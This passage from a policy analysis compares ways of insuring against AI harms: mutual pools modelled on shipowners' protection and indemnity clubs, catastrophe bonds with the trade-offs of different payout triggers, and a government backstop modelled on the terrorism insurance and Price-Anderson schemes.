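*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes a different kind of AI mutual, based on the protection and indemnity clubs that insure shipowners against liability for harm to others. British shipowners founded the first club in 1855, after a new law exposed them to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers would not cover. According to Afroze, twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

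Shipowners sit on each club's board, but professional managers run the club. A member that neglects safety or training may pay more or lose its cover. When a claim exceeds $10 million, all twelve clubs share the excess, and together they buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion.

Afroze would set up similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and recruitment. Companies that sell or use AI would have to join once they passed a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover money from any member that had broken its rules. Each pool would pay up to $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would provide further cover above that.

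These pools would have many members and frequent claims, so they could learn which precautions work. They could require a hospital to check an AI system's advice or test a recruitment tool for bias. But most members would be deployers or sellers of applications, so the pools would have no more power over the leading developers than a deployer's insurer has today.

Sharing large claims between pools is also riskier for AI than for ships. One shipwreck does not usually make another more likely, but a hospital, a bank and an employer may all use the same model. If that model failed, all the pools could face large claims at once, and none would have money to spare for the others.

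### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also transfer risk to investors instead of insurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs.

The likely buyers of the bonds are hedge funds, specialist funds that invest in insurance risks, and other large institutions. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want an additional return of four to six times that, which makes the interest 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

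The contract has to define what counts as a catastrophe, and every definition has a weakness.

| What triggers payment | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Matches what the developer owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| Someone measures a defined event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Fast | Hard to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe |
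| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No dispute over whose model was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

Reti and Weil suggest setting money aside when a measured event occurs and releasing it when a court rules. This would stop the money from disappearing during a lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

The investors would have money at stake, but each would probably have too little to make paying for inspections worthwhile. Some might not care about safety. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares, which would probably fall after an AI disaster. An investor with a large enough bet would profit from the disaster.

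Reti and Weil therefore leave the inspection to independent assessors, who would score each developer on a *Catastrophic Risk Index*. Safer developers would pay less interest. To sell the bonds, developers would have to publish measures of risk and let outsiders audit them. This could produce useful public information, although the assessors would have a conflict of interest if the developers paid them. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could benefit from such a market.

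The bonds would be too small at first to change a developer's plans. If a developer pays $10 million a year in interest, even a perfect safety score cannot save it more than that, so it would not buy a $20 million precaution just to lower its interest. It could also decline to issue bonds unless a regulator required them.

Reti and Weil argue that it would be informative if nobody bought the bonds, because this could mean the danger is greater than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger, or did not want another investment that would lose money when technology shares fell.

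### A state backstop

The government could promise to pay for losses that insurers, mutuals and bonds cannot cover. It has done this for terrorism, which American insurers covered in ordinary business policies at no extra charge until the 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires the US government to share insurers' losses from attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. Britain set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. Both schemes now cover some cyberattacks.

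CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI modeled on Price-Anderson rather than the terrorism law. Trout and colleagues regard the terrorism law as a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness. Under the CSIS proposal, private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. Developers would lose a great deal of their own money before taxpayers lost any. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each would owe $4 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, but a smaller developer might not be able to.

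Whether a state backstop subsidises risk depends mostly on what the developer still owes. If the government pays the victims and then recovers as much as it can from the developer, the developer has about as much to lose as before. If the law also caps the developer's liability, as Price-Anderson does for reactor owners, somebody else pays for harm that the developer could have afforded to cover.

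In 2024, Trout argued that a liability cap would do little damage if lawmakers set it well above what developers could pay, and that raising it far beyond $200 billion would not make developers more careful. This argument was more convincing when the leading start-ups were much smaller. Anthropic's shares are now worth far more than $200 billion, so a cap at that level could protect its shareholders from losses they would otherwise bear.

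A government could charge for its guarantee. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost the government $500 billion. A free guarantee is then worth $500 million a year to whoever would otherwise bear the loss. If the government charged the developer that amount and lowered the charge as the risk fell, a precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $250 million a year. That saving would easily cover the $20 million precaution, and it is a much stronger incentive than any private insurer could offer.

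But the government would have to know the probability. If it underestimated the probability by a factor of 50, as the Rasmussen Report apparently did for reactors, it would charge $10 million, and halving the probability would save the developer only $5 million. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help set the price but says they need considerable work first. The government would also need its own access to the developer's models and records, since the stake it takes on through a guarantee doesn't come with any information.

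CSIS wants Congress to wait for data on AI losses before putting a backstop into effect, and to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It adds that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turned out to be enough. That is true of payments to victims, but a free guarantee can encourage developers and their insurers to take more risk even in years when nobody claims on it.

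A state backstop may also be hard to withdraw. Congress has extended Price-Anderson's cover for new reactors five times, most recently to 2065. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that a Senate committee had a new bill to extend the terrorism backstop, nearly 25 years after the September 11 attacks that led to it. If Congress offers AI developers a free guarantee to get a market started, it will probably keep the guarantee long after the market could manage without it.
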